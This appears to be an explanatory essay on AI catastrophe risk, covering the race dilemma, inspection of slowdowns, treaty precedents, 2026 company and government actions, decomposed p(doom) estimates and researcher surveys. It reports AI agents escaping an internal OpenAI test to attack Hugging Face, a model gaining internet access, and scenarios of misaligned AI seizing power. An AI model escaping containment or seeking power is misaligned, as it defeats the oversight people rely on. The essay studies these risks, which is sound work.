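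When the danger is only 10%, trust doesn't help, because each developer does better by racing whatever the other does. Both end up with 8.1, though each would get 10 if neither raced. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applies the term to the AI industry. With these payoffs, this changes when the danger passes one in three.

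A slowdown requires both developers to believe in the danger. If one puts the chance of disaster at 40% and the other at 10%, the second will race, and the first will race too if it knows this. Evidence that convinces everyone may therefore do more to bring about a slowdown than stronger evidence that convinces only one company's researchers.

The example leaves out some reasons for hope. Each careless developer probably adds to the danger, whereas in the example a second racer adds none, so a worried developer has more reason to hold back than the example implies. Developers also choose repeatedly, so one can slow down a little, see whether the others follow, and speed up again if they don't.

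### How inspections change the choice

Suppose the danger is 10% and inspectors catch 80% of cheating, early enough for the honest developer to start racing too. A developer that cheats gets 13.5 if it isn't caught and 8.1 if it is, for an average of about 9.2, which is less than the 10 it would get by keeping the agreement. Any detection rate above about 65% is enough to make cheating worse than complying. The honest developer also has less to fear, because it averages about 7 if the other cheats, compared with 2.7 without inspections. Inspections can therefore support a slowdown between developers who think the danger is fairly small. They can't help if one side expects to win a race so easily that it prefers racing to a joint slowdown.

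Governments could also agree to a deal that isn't worth cheating on. *P(doom)* (Ronacher, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that a deal with China needs "ironclad verifiability" unless it is so limited that breaking it "would not be militarily existential". Rough inspection is enough for a delay of a few weeks, but a ten-year halt needs much better inspection, because a government that cheated for ten years might gain a decisive advantage.

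Within a company, outside evaluators can read the code and question the staff. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, and thinks they are the key to checking any promise to slow down. Countries are unlikely to give each other that much access, so most proposals for a treaty rely on counting chips. Few factories can make the most advanced chips, and large data centres are hard to hide. But counting chips becomes less useful as methods improve. If the number of chips needed for a given ability halved every year, a project that needs 100,000 today would need about 100 in ten years.

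Alexander prefers a slowdown to a complete stop because small groups outside American and Chinese control could eventually race ahead. He thinks a well-designed pause could gain 20 to 50 years, but he sees only a 15% chance that negotiations would produce one if the United States approached China now.

### Precedents for restraint

In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to cut production of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), ozone-damaging chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined, and production has almost ended. Scientists had reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, so governments were responding to damage they could measure. American officials calculated that cuts by the United States would be worth making even if other countries did nothing, because the cuts would prevent so many skin cancers. DuPont,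 the largest producer, expected to sell substitutes. Members restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, and from 1990 a fund helped poorer countries with the cost.

A treaty on AI could copy the Montreal Protocol's fund and trade restrictions, since a few countries control the supply of advanced chips. The rest would be harder to copy. Nobody sells a safe substitute for superintelligence, although less capable AI might provide many of the same benefits. A country that slows down alone gives up money and perhaps military strength. Cheating would also be harder to detect, because training an AI leaves no trace in the air comparable to that of CFCs. When emissions of one banned CFC rose after 2012, researchers detected the rise in air samples and traced much of it to eastern China, and emissions later fell again.

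Nuclear agreements are a closer comparison in that the main parties were enemies. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them now, partly because of the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. Countries without the bomb accepted inspections in return for help with civilian nuclear power and a promise that the existing nuclear powers would work towards disarmament. Inspectors can keep track of enriched uranium and plutonium because both are hard to make. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union also agreed to limit their missiles. By then each side could count the other's missile silos by satellite, and each could already destroy the other, so a few more missiles made little difference.

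Advanced chips resemble enriched uranium in being hard to make and fairly easy to count. But a finished AI model is easy to copy, and chips earn a great deal of money, which missiles do not. Another year of progress in AI might also give one side a decisive advantage, which another hundred missiles would not have done in 1972. The nuclear record is much less encouraging about stopping a technology before rivals have it. In 1946 the United States proposed that an international agency own all dangerous nuclear facilities. The Soviet Union refused and tested its own bomb in 1949. It later signed the 1972 convention banning biological weapons, which had no system of inspections, and then ran a huge secret programme to make such weapons.

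Scientists have also paused their own research. In 1974 the biologist Paul Berg and several colleagues asked researchers worldwide to postpone certain experiments that combined DNA from different species. About 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975. They agreed to restart most of the work with precautions that matched the risk, including using bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory. The US National Institutes of Health issued rules the following year.

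The Asilomar pause was short, and the scientists knew what they wanted to do with it. Few of them stood to lose money, and the National Institutes of Health could withhold grants from anyone who broke its rules. AI companies depend on investors, and no single funder can discipline them. But like the Asilomar scientists, they may now have a clear use for a pause. Amodei says a pause made little sense in 2023 because researchers couldn't learn much about alignment from models that weak. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" and thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

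### What companies did in 2026

The events of 2026 give more direct evidence about whether AI companies will hold back. In the first version of its safety policy, Anthropic promised to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability (GovAI, *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*). It dropped the promise in February 2026, arguing that if careful companies stopped alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (quoted in Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). This is the position of the developer in the table who slows down while the other races. According to Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders who follow the matter closely think Anthropic broke its commitments, and some concluded that no company's safety promises are worth anything.

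Attitudes changed in July, when OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident had forced the company to pause training. A week later, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown, in case one became necessary. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta were among them (Fortune, 2026). The signatories said competition was too intense for any company to slow down alone (Axios).

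OpenAI has briefly paused some of its work without waiting for other developers. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules*. It then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI says it now trains such models without live internet access and can halt a job's output within 35 seconds. A short pause can lead to improvements like these, though a model's containment is easier to fix than its values.

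Amodei published his September essay between those two pauses. He argued that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of misaligned agents might take over much of the internet. Altman, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft agreed within hours, according to Parekh, so several of the main competitors seemed to share an estimate of the danger. Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, their largest chip supplier, did not agree, and the Trump administration called it a hoax.

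In November Amodei proposed a legal waiting period before a company could use a new frontier model (one of the most advanced) to help build the next one. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that he recommends 60 to 90 days and that Anthropic has adopted 14 days for itself. If a company finished four such models a year, 14-day waits would cover 15% of the year, while 60- to 90-day waits would cover between two-thirds and nearly all of it. The company could still use its older models during the waits.

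Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks everyone should wait at least 60 days, but his company waits less than a quarter of that while others need not wait at all. The difference gives a rough idea of how much competition reduces caution. Anthropic may lengthen the period, and it has made larger sacrifices. It delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, and Parekh says it was moving over 100 more technical staff to safety and security work. But Amodei describes these steps as experiments rather than permanent commitments, so Anthropic could drop them as it dropped its earlier promise.

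Some critics think companies shouldn't be making these decisions at all. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei about the dangers of a race but points out that Anthropic is winning it. Mowshowitz objects that a company trying to stay ahead in order to set a good example also pushes everyone else to go faster.

### What governments did in 2026

The US government showed in June that it can stop a model's release quickly. It used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, and let Anthropic release them again on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes these events and argues that an officially voluntary scheme had become a licensing system in practice.

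This kind of restraint doesn't depend on trust between companies, so it avoids part of the race problem. But a rule that covers only releases leaves a large gap. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face escaped during a test inside the company, so such a rule would not have stopped them. The law Amodei proposes would let government or licensed testers block training and internal use as well as releases.

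President Trump considered further controls after the OpenAI incident, according to Semafor. In September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page agreement that calls for outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Amodei called it only "a start". California's attorney general and a state senator have introduced a bill that would set "speed limits" on AI (CBS News, 2026, *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails*).

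American and Chinese leaders have begun to talk about AI. When Xi Jinping visited Washington in September, the two governments agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents and, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), to speed up work on military crisis communications. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that they also planned a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", due to meet by November. In Shenzhen in November, Trump and Xi agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI. Neither side has explained how this will work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

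None of these agreements limits how fast either country develops AI, but they could lead to one that does. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and nine years later they agreed to limit their missiles. If Amodei is right about how fast AI is improving, nine years would be far too long to wait.

The two leaders also don't seem equally worried. *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) reports that Trump has repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI could threaten humanity, while Xi has insisted that it develop under human control. Xi's position may be partly strategic, since the country that is behind gains most from a slowdown.

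### The danger of central control

A government or agency strong enough to stop dangerous AI everywhere might also be strong enough to rule everyone. It would need to know where the chips are and be able to shut down any project. As training became cheaper, it would have to watch smaller and smaller groups. If it kept advanced AI for its own use, nobody else would have comparable AI to resist it with. This could lead to a permanent dictatorship, which Greaves counts as an existential catastrophe.

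Some opponents of a slowdown already object to a milder version of this. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) says Huang and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg fear that a small group of gatekeepers will control AI. Ronacher, a programmer, would rather have companies publish their models for anyone to run. He thinks wide access would slow the race by itself, because the few companies in front would profit less from their lead. But if a published model turned out to be dangerous, its makers could not fix or switch off every copy.

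The US government's dispute with Anthropic shows that officials can misuse even limited powers. Anthropic had asked for assurances that the military wouldn't use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused and declared the company a supply chain risk. In August, a federal court in California ruled that one such declaration was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In September, an appeals court upheld a parallel declaration made under a different law (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026). Anyone who wants the government to license AI has to consider what it might demand in return.

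In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander gives some reasons to worry less about someone using AI to seize power. He doubts that a company's chief executive could secretly make an AI loyal to himself, because he would need help from alignment and security staff. He finds a government coup more frightening but thinks Americans would have many chances to notice and prevent one. He adds that even a successful dictator might have no reason to be cruel once he was secure and everyone was rich. That last argument offers little reassurance to anyone who agrees with MacAskill that a comfortable society can still lose most of what matters. Alexander's confidence about coups also depends on AI not having replaced the staff and soldiers who would refuse to take part.

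A long pause has other dangers. Alexander guesses that over a 30-year pause, there would be a 5% chance that humanity destroyed itself with biological weapons, another 5% for nuclear weapons and 5% for social decline. Together these come to 15%, nearly as much as the 20% risk he sees from AI. He still favours a pause, partly because it might make dictatorship less likely and partly because it might not last 30 years. He thinks a five-year pause is an easy choice.

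Racing could also concentrate power, since the winner of a race to superintelligence might be able to dominate everyone else. Careful design can reduce the risk that a slowdown concentrates power. Inspectors can watch data centres without watching private citizens, rival governments can check each other, and emergency powers can expire unless legislators renew them. These protections are easier to keep in a limited agreement, such as a 60-day waiting period, which gives officials far less power than a permanent worldwide halt would.

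How much of this risk is worth accepting depends on how dangerous AI itself is. Suppose strict worldwide control would cut the risk of AI takeover by three-quarters but add a 15% risk of permanent tyranny, and that the two outcomes are equally bad. Someone who puts the risk of takeover without such control at 40% should support it, because the total risk would fall to 25%. If they put it at 10%, the total would rise to 17.5%, and they would do better with a more modest agreement.

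## Estimating the odds by breaking them into steps

Strict worldwide control of AI may be worth its dangers if the risk of takeover is 40%, but not if it is 10%, so it matters how people arrive at such figures. A common method is to break an outcome into steps, estimate the chance of each and multiply the results. People who use it get very different answers because they list different steps and make different assumptions about what happens if a step fails.

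### Six steps to a catastrophe

Carlsmith (2021) made the best-known estimate of this kind in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report he wrote at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. He estimates the probability that AI systems seeking power in ways nobody intended will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. His argument is conjunctive, meaning that several things must all happen for the catastrophe to occur. He considers systems that make and carry out plans, understand what they could gain from power, and outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion.

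He estimates how likely each premise is if all the earlier ones are true. The table also shows the forecaster Eli Lifland's estimates for the same premises, from *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| By 2070, people can build such systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 90% |
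| Safe systems are much harder to build than ones that would seek power but still look attractive to use | 40% | 75% |
| Some systems in use seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 90% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 80% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 95% |
| All six | 5% | 30% |

Carlsmith put the chance that safe systems would be difficult to build at only 40%, because an AI with imperfect goals can still be safe if it behaves well in the situations it meets. He also expected testing to expose many of the faults. And he saw a big difference between $1 trillion of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, and the end of human control.

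In May 2022 he added a note raising his overall estimate to more than 10%. He had never put much weight on the exact number. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood.

Lifland's figure for each premise is at most double Carlsmith's, but his overall probability is almost six times as high. Moderate disagreements about several steps can therefore look like a huge disagreement about the conclusion.

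The first two premises are much easier to believe now than they were in 2021. In 2026, AI agents proved new theorems and broke into other companies' computers, and developers are competing to make the agents more capable. If both premises are certain, multiplying the other four probabilities gives about 10%. But those four also need reconsidering, since the same events are evidence about how well developers control their systems.

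### Five chances to avoid one

The philosophy blogger Matthew Adelstein, who writes as Bentham's Bulldog, reached a lower figure in a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He listed five things that could prevent a disaster and estimated the chance that each would work if the ones before it had failed. Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, confirmed with him what each step meant before publishing a rebuttal.

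| What might prevent disaster | Chance that it does | Risk remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever builds AI that could decide to seize power | 10% | 90% |
| Ordinary training makes such AI safe enough | 70% | 27% |
| Researchers find better methods, and developers use them | 70% | 8.1% |
| AI does something alarming, and people shut it down and ban it | 60% | 3.2% |
| AI is unable to defeat humanity | 20% | 2.6% |

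Adelstein calls himself an optimist by the standards of people who have studied the subject, but he doesn't find 2.6% comforting. He thinks it means a misaligned superintelligence is more likely to kill a given person than a car accident is. He gives a separate 8% chance to disasters in which people misuse AI, so the 2.6% is only about a quarter of the catastrophic risk he estimates.

Harms is least convinced by the shutdown step. The AI has to do something frightening, and people have to notice, act together, win, and then keep a ban in place more or less permanently. If each of these had an 80% chance, all five would happen only 33% of the time. Using 33% instead of 60% raises Adelstein's total to 4.4%. Harms thinks governments would be more likely to respond to a disaster by taking over the research and racing each other.

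The hacking by OpenAI's agents in 2026 was a partial test. It led to short pauses and voluntary agreements but not a ban. However, Adelstein had told Harms that a sufficient warning might be an AI committing murder or running a criminal enterprise for a long time, so he could reasonably say the hacking was too mild.

Harms also objects that Adelstein's number counts the chance that people will stop in time. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence with present methods. The chance that people will stop, which is what MIRI is campaigning for, is no reason to doubt that claim. Without the steps in which people either never build the AI or shut it down, Adelstein's other figures give a risk of 7.2%. That is a fairer number to compare with the book's near-certainty, though it is still far lower.

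### Two questions instead of six

Writing in Astral Codex Ten in June 2026, Scott Alexander estimates the odds in only two steps. He gives a 20% chance that the first AIs humanity could no longer stop will want to eliminate it. If they don't, he gives a 30% chance that something else permanently limits humanity's potential, such as AIs that are partly misaligned or serve an abhorrent regime, or a nuclear war or engineered plague on the way to superintelligence. The chance of a good outcome, which requires avoiding both dangers, is 80% × 70%, or 56%.

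If companies followed only normal commercial incentives, his 20% would become 50%. With the other danger still at 30%, the chance of a good outcome would fall to 35%. That may be too high, because a society that took less care over alignment would probably also take less care to prevent coups and wars.

These figures imply a 44% chance of losing most of what humanity could have had, yet Alexander gives his p(doom) as 20%. The other 24 points come from futures in which AI never has the goal of eliminating anyone. Some of the remaining 56% still falls short of utopia. He sees a 40% chance that the world of 2100 will seem like a utopia to its inhabitants, and only a 20% chance that it would also seem like one to us.

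### When survival is the thing that needs steps

Nate Soares reviewed the 2021 report in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. He found it clear and well reasoned but thought its 5% estimate was "much too low". Soares (2022) explains part of his disagreement in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*. People kept telling him that he seemed to expect a catastrophe that would require an unlikely series of events. He replies that survival is the outcome that requires many things to go right.

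Soares makes a disjunctive argument that advanced AI will probably end in ruin, meaning that any one of several failures could be enough to cause it. He lists more than a dozen things that have to go right, in three groups. A careful developer has to have enough time and no interference from governments. Researchers have to notice every lethal problem early enough to solve it, mostly without an advanced AI to study. And the organisation that builds the AI has to tell real solutions from fake ones under great pressure and keep its methods from leaking to less careful rivals. He therefore puts the chance of ruin within our lifetimes above 90%.

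He accepts that the requirements are correlated, since a civilisation able to solve one of these problems is more likely to solve the others, so he doesn't get this figure by multiplying their separate chances. Survival is likelier than that product, and adding requirements to the list can't push its probability below the chance that he is wrong about human competence. But he thinks human competence is low, and cites the US government's response to COVID, when it banned private testing and confiscated protective equipment that states had bought.

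Soares also concedes that some requirements could substitute for others. For example, a good enough technical solution might make worldwide coordination unnecessary. That weakens the argument, because the list is much less alarming if not every item on it is essential. A reader of the post added that Soares assumes, without listing it as a premise, that an early rogue AI would defeat humanity.

Alexander describes the same situation the other way round. He can think of "lots of stories for how we win", and says all of them would have to fail for misalignment to lead to disaster.

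### How much the default matters

Suppose six things are independent and each has an 80% chance of happening. The chance that all six happen is about 26%. The risk of disaster is therefore about 26% if disaster requires all six, as in Carlsmith's argument, and about 74% if safety requires all six, as in Soares's. The steps seem equally plausible in both cases, but the risks differ because missing a single step is assumed to prevent disaster in the first case and to cause it in the second.

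There are also cases in between. Suppose the six things are safeguards, each 80% likely to work. If a single failure is fatal, the chance of safety is 26%. If people can survive any one failure, it is 66%, and if they can survive any two, it is 90%. So the number of failures people could survive can matter more than whether each safeguard is 75% or 85% reliable. Yudkowsky's claim that humanity gets only one try is partly a claim about that number.

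There is a case for each default. Humans are in control now, so it is natural to ask what would have to happen for them to lose it. But once many developers can build dangerous AI, safety has to hold for all of them. Lifland thinks the six-premise format obscures this, because it encourages readers to imagine one system or group of systems and ask whether it would take over. If each of twenty developers has an independent 5% chance of causing a takeover, the chance that at least one does is 64%.

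He suggests thinking about AI like a board game, in which players look for positions that make a win very likely. For AI, such a position might be reached when the main developers have slowed down and trustworthy systems watch for dangerous ones. Carlsmith replied that asking whether humanity will reach a nearly ideal state brings in too many other questions, including misuse, mediocre futures and disasters unrelated to AI. But he agreed that it matters whether the world reaches a point at which nobody will deploy an AI that disempowers humanity. Asking about that narrower goal avoids most of his objection.

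### Comparing effort instead of counting steps

In a 2023 talk, Katja Grace estimated the risk without treating either safety or disaster as the default. She imagined all the useful thinking that AI will do, which she called cognitive labour, and asked how much of it would serve good futures and how much bad ones.

For illustration, she supposed that agents with goals of their own do 28% of AI's cognitive labour and have to spend half of it on the work people gave them, which leaves 14% of the total for their own goals. AI tools do the other 72%, and she guessed that the agents would gain control of a fifth of it, which adds another 14%. If half of the agents' goals are bad, about 14% of all AI labour serves bad goals.

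Bad goals could still win even if their average share is 14%, because the share could be tiny in most possible worlds and very large in some. When Grace used a range of values for each quantity, more labour went to bad futures than to good ones in 27% of worlds. She lowered this to about 18% because AIs with different bad goals might work against each other and people might keep owning most of the money and property. Her overall estimate was 19% after she added other ways that AI could ruin the future, but she warned the audience that it might change the next day.

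Unlike the other estimates, this method has no all-or-nothing steps, so a few good or badly behaved agents don't automatically decide the outcome. Its main weakness is that it assumes the side with more labour usually wins. A small group of AIs might succeed with a surprise attack, and a large amount of well-meant work might achieve little if people can't coordinate it.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

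In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination. He gave each a 50% chance and put the overall chance at about 2%. Yudkowsky wrote about this in *The multiple stage fallacy* after Trump had passed the first four stages. By Silver's reasoning, Trump's chance should then have been 25%, but prediction markets put it at 74%. Yudkowsky accepts that a low estimate at the start might have been sensible. He thinks the mistake was to judge the later stages without imagining how different the world would look if Trump had passed the earlier ones.

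In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Jeff Kaufman defends the method. Yudkowsky's other example was Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics (freezing people in the hope of reviving them later) works. Kaufman points out that businesses routinely estimate sales by working out what share of people pass each stage on the way to a purchase, and that this works better for them than guessing the final figure directly. But businesses can usually measure how many customers pass each stage, and there is no way to measure how often civilisations survive superintelligence.

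Multiplying conditional probabilities is mathematically correct, but Yudkowsky describes three ways people get the numbers wrong: they neglect how the steps depend on one another, leave out other routes to the same outcome, or choose middling probabilities.

Adelstein's two steps about alignment show why dependence matters. Suppose alignment is equally likely to be easy or hard. If it is easy, ordinary training and later research each have a 5% chance of failing, and if it is hard, each has a 55% chance. Averaged over both cases, each fails 30% of the time, as in Adelstein's table. But both fail 15% of the time, not the 9% we would get if the failures were independent, because most failures happen when alignment is hard. Once ordinary training has failed, the chance that research will fail too is 51%.

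Adelstein says he allowed for this by estimating each step on the assumption that the earlier ones had failed, but Harms doubts that he fully did so. Adelstein's reasons for expecting better methods to succeed include steering AI with reinforcement learning, but by that stage ordinary reinforcement learning has already failed. If the chance that research fails is 51% and the chance of a successful shutdown is 33%, his total rises from 2.6% to about 7%.

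Getting past one step doesn't always make the next one easier. In a comment under *Generalization and the multiple stage fallacy*, a reader imagines developers who fix each problem only after it appears. Their record is a reason to doubt that they will prevent the next problem, and they would need to do that if it were lethal. Developers who had prevented each earlier problem would deserve more trust.

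Dependence between steps can also be a reason not to lower an estimate. Alexander gives a 40% chance that the United States and China will agree to a well-designed pause before AI becomes unstoppable. He doesn't cut his p(doom) from 20% to 12% in response, as he might if he assumed that a pause removes the danger. He declines partly because a pause is more likely in worlds that would have gone well anyway, and partly because it might only postpone the danger.

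Leaving out some routes to an outcome makes it seem less likely than it is. Carlsmith calls the product of his probabilities a lower bound for this reason. Someone might build a dangerous system out of curiosity, for instance, without any strong incentive, and Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for cases like this. Lifland would raise his 30% to 35–40% to cover every kind of existential catastrophe involving AI. Harms adds that people might gradually lose influence to AI without any takeover, or that one rogue system might hold humanity hostage even if nearly all the others were aligned. Omitted routes matter less when only one route is likely, as Kaufman argues in defense of his steps for cryonics, but AI could cause a catastrophe in several ways.

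People also avoid very high and very low probabilities because they sound overconfident, so anyone can make an outcome seem unlikely by dividing it into more steps. *Generalization and the multiple stage fallacy* is a dialogue that uses this point against pessimists. Its pessimist argues that two dozen things will change when AI surpasses humans, and that developers won't handle them all correctly on the first try. If each independently has a 95% chance of going well, the chance that all do is only 29%. For a 90% chance overall, each would need about 99.6%, which sounds absurdly confident. But a similar argument would show that nobody could build an AI that makes attractive pictures, since it would have to get hands, birds, colours and composition right. Such AIs exist because these problems have a common solution.

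Harms gives an example in which the same habit exaggerates danger. Someone might divide the next century into single years and assume a 99% chance of surviving superintelligence in each, because that sounds reasonable. This implies a 63% chance of disaster within the century. A 99.9% chance for each year would imply about 10%, but the person never considered which guess was better.

Adding up the chances of separate routes can cause a similar error. TFD, in *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy*, notes that small overestimates accumulate when someone lists many ways an outcome could happen. If ten routes to disaster each have a 2% chance and can't happen together, the total is 20%. If someone gives each route 5%, which sounds just as modest, the total is 50%. TFD rarely sees anyone do this sum openly. More often, people call the case for disaster disjunctive and leave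 the impression that disaster must be likely.

### Checking an estimate

It helps to begin with what the number measures, because published estimates often answer different questions.

| Estimate | What it covers | Time limit | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | Catastrophe from AI that seeks power | 2070 | 5%, later above 10% |
| Lifland | The same six premises | 2070 | 30% |
| Adelstein | Misaligned AI kills or disempowers everyone | None | 2.6% |
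| Alexander | AI eliminates humanity, or something else permanently limits its potential | None | 44% |
| Soares | Ruin from misaligned AI | Our lifetimes | Above 90% |
| Grace | AI agents with bad goals control the future | None | 18% |

For each step, a reader can ask what would happen if it failed. If the answer is "we would probably be fine" or "we would probably be doomed", that is an assumption about the default outcome, and it needs its own evidence. Rewriting an argument for disaster as a list of what safety would require, or the reverse, often exposes these assumptions. The probabilities from the two versions should add up to 100%, and if they don't, at least one of them is wrong.

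Combining steps is a good test for middling numbers. Carlsmith reduced his six premises to three, with chances of 65%, 35% and 20%, and still got about 5%. He admitted that this was a weak check because he was used to thinking in terms of the original six. Harms would replace Adelstein's five steps with two: people might not build superintelligence, and if they do, it might turn out fine. Adelstein's figures imply a 2.9% chance of disaster if people build it. Anyone who considers that number directly and finds it far too low or too high has a reason to recheck the separate steps.

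A reader can test whether the steps depend on each other by imagining news that all the earlier ones have happened. For Carlsmith's fifth premise, this means picturing a world in which AI systems have already done $1 trillion of damage despite years of warnings, and asking whether 40% still seems like the right probability that they go on to disempower humanity permanently. If the same reason for hope or fear appears under two steps, the estimate may be counting it twice.

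Changing one number at a time also shows which premises affect the total most. Raising Carlsmith's last premise from 95% to 100% makes almost no difference, but raising the premise that safe systems are difficult to build from 40% to 100% increases the total from 5% to 13%. For someone who starts from his figures, evidence about that difficulty therefore matters much more than evidence about the last premise.

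Finally, a reader can ask whether the remaining uncertainty affects the decision. In the earlier example, strict worldwide control was worthwhile only if the risk of takeover without it was above 20%. Carlsmith's range of 1% to 40% falls on both sides of that threshold, so his estimate can't settle whether to accept such control. It can still justify less drastic measures, such as more alignment research, which would be worth funding even at 1%.

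## What surveys and forecasters say, and how far to trust the numbers

Carlsmith, Adelstein and Alexander each built an estimate from their own judgements about separate steps. Surveys and forecasting tournaments collect estimates from many people, usually without asking them to estimate each step. These estimates vary enormously, but many participants who see a real chance of catastrophe also expect AI to do a lot of good.

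### What AI researchers expect

In 1973, the British AI researcher Donald Michie reported a poll of 67 British and American computer scientists. Of those who answered a question about the risk of machines eventually taking over human affairs, about half called it negligible, most of the others substantial, and a few overwhelming.

In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) describe that poll and report a larger one they ran in 2012 and 2013. They asked people to suppose that machines will one day do most jobs at least as well as a typical human, and to divide 100% among five possible long-run effects on humanity. On average, respondents gave 24% to an extremely good effect, 28% to a good one, 17% to a neutral one, 13% to a bad one and 18% to an extremely bad one, meaning an existential catastrophe. The paper's abstract mentions the roughly one-in-three chance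 of a bad or extremely bad outcome, but not the 52% chance of a good or extremely good one.

| Group | Replies | Good or extremely good | Neutral | Bad | Extremely bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 41% | 23% | 17% | 18% |
| Conferences on human-level AI | 72 of 111 | 53% | 12% | 12% | 24% |
| Greek AI researchers | 26 of 250 | 61% | 20% | 13% | 6% |
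| The 100 most cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 60% | 19% | 13% | 8% |

Two-thirds of the replies came from people at conferences that Müller or Bostrom had organised or hosted, and those people were much more worried about catastrophe than the other two groups. A poll with more of the most cited authors would have produced a more optimistic result.

In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues put a similar question to far more people, surveying 2,778 researchers in October 2023 who had recently published in six leading AI conferences and journals. They asked respondents to imagine machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and 68% thought a good outcome more likely than a bad one. The median respondent gave a 10% chance to an extremely good outcome, such as rapid growth in human flourishing, and 5% to an extremely bad one,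 such as human extinction.

Many respondents took both extremes seriously. Among those who leaned towards a good outcome, 48% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad one, and among those who leaned towards a bad outcome, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good one. The median probability of an extremely good outcome was 20% in the 2016 version of the survey and 10% in the later one, while the median for an extremely bad outcome was 5% in both.

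The respondents were split on what speed of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic, with 35% choosing slower than the current speed, 27% the current speed and 39% faster. But 70% wanted society to prioritise safety research more. The organisers ran another wave in 2024, though AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey still lists its results as coming soon.

### How wording and selection affect the answers

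The 2023 survey also gave each person one of three questions about extinction. The broadest was how likely future AI advances are to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. The 1,321 people who answered it gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is much higher because some people gave very high probabilities, so two accurate news reports of this result could give very different figures.

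Another version of the question asked how likely the same outcome was to happen because people couldn't control AI. That is only one way for AI to cause extinction, so it can't be more likely than extinction from AI by any cause, yet the median answer was higher, at 10%. Different people answered the two questions, so nobody contradicted themselves, but the difference suggests that naming a cause makes a disaster easier to imagine.

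The same researchers gave machines an even chance of being able to do every *task* better than people by 2047, but every *occupation* only by 2116. An occupation is more or less a collection of tasks, yet the two dates are almost seventy years apart, and Grace and colleagues can't explain the gap.

An even larger effect appeared in an experiment that AI Impacts discusses. Researchers told people about unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and then asked them to state the risk of extinction as "1 in X". Their answers were nearly a million times smaller than those of people who gave percentages. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, doubts that her respondents wrote 5% when they meant something tiny, because someone who thought the chance was one in a million and wanted a whole number would more naturally write 0% or 1%. She also points out that researchers who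 have thought hard about the subject give numbers similar to or slightly higher than those from researchers who haven't.

Critics also suspect that worried researchers were more likely to take part. The organisers wrote to about 20,000 people, and roughly 15% replied. The invitation didn't mention risk, and many respondents received $50. Respondents who had thought little or not at all about the effects of machines smarter than humans also gave a median of 5%, so campaigners can't explain that figure. However, the 85% who didn't reply wouldn't have to be very different from respondents to change it. On the question about extremely bad outcomes, 58% of respondents gave at least 5%. If fewer than about 49% of non-respondents would have done so, the median for the whole group would be below 5%.

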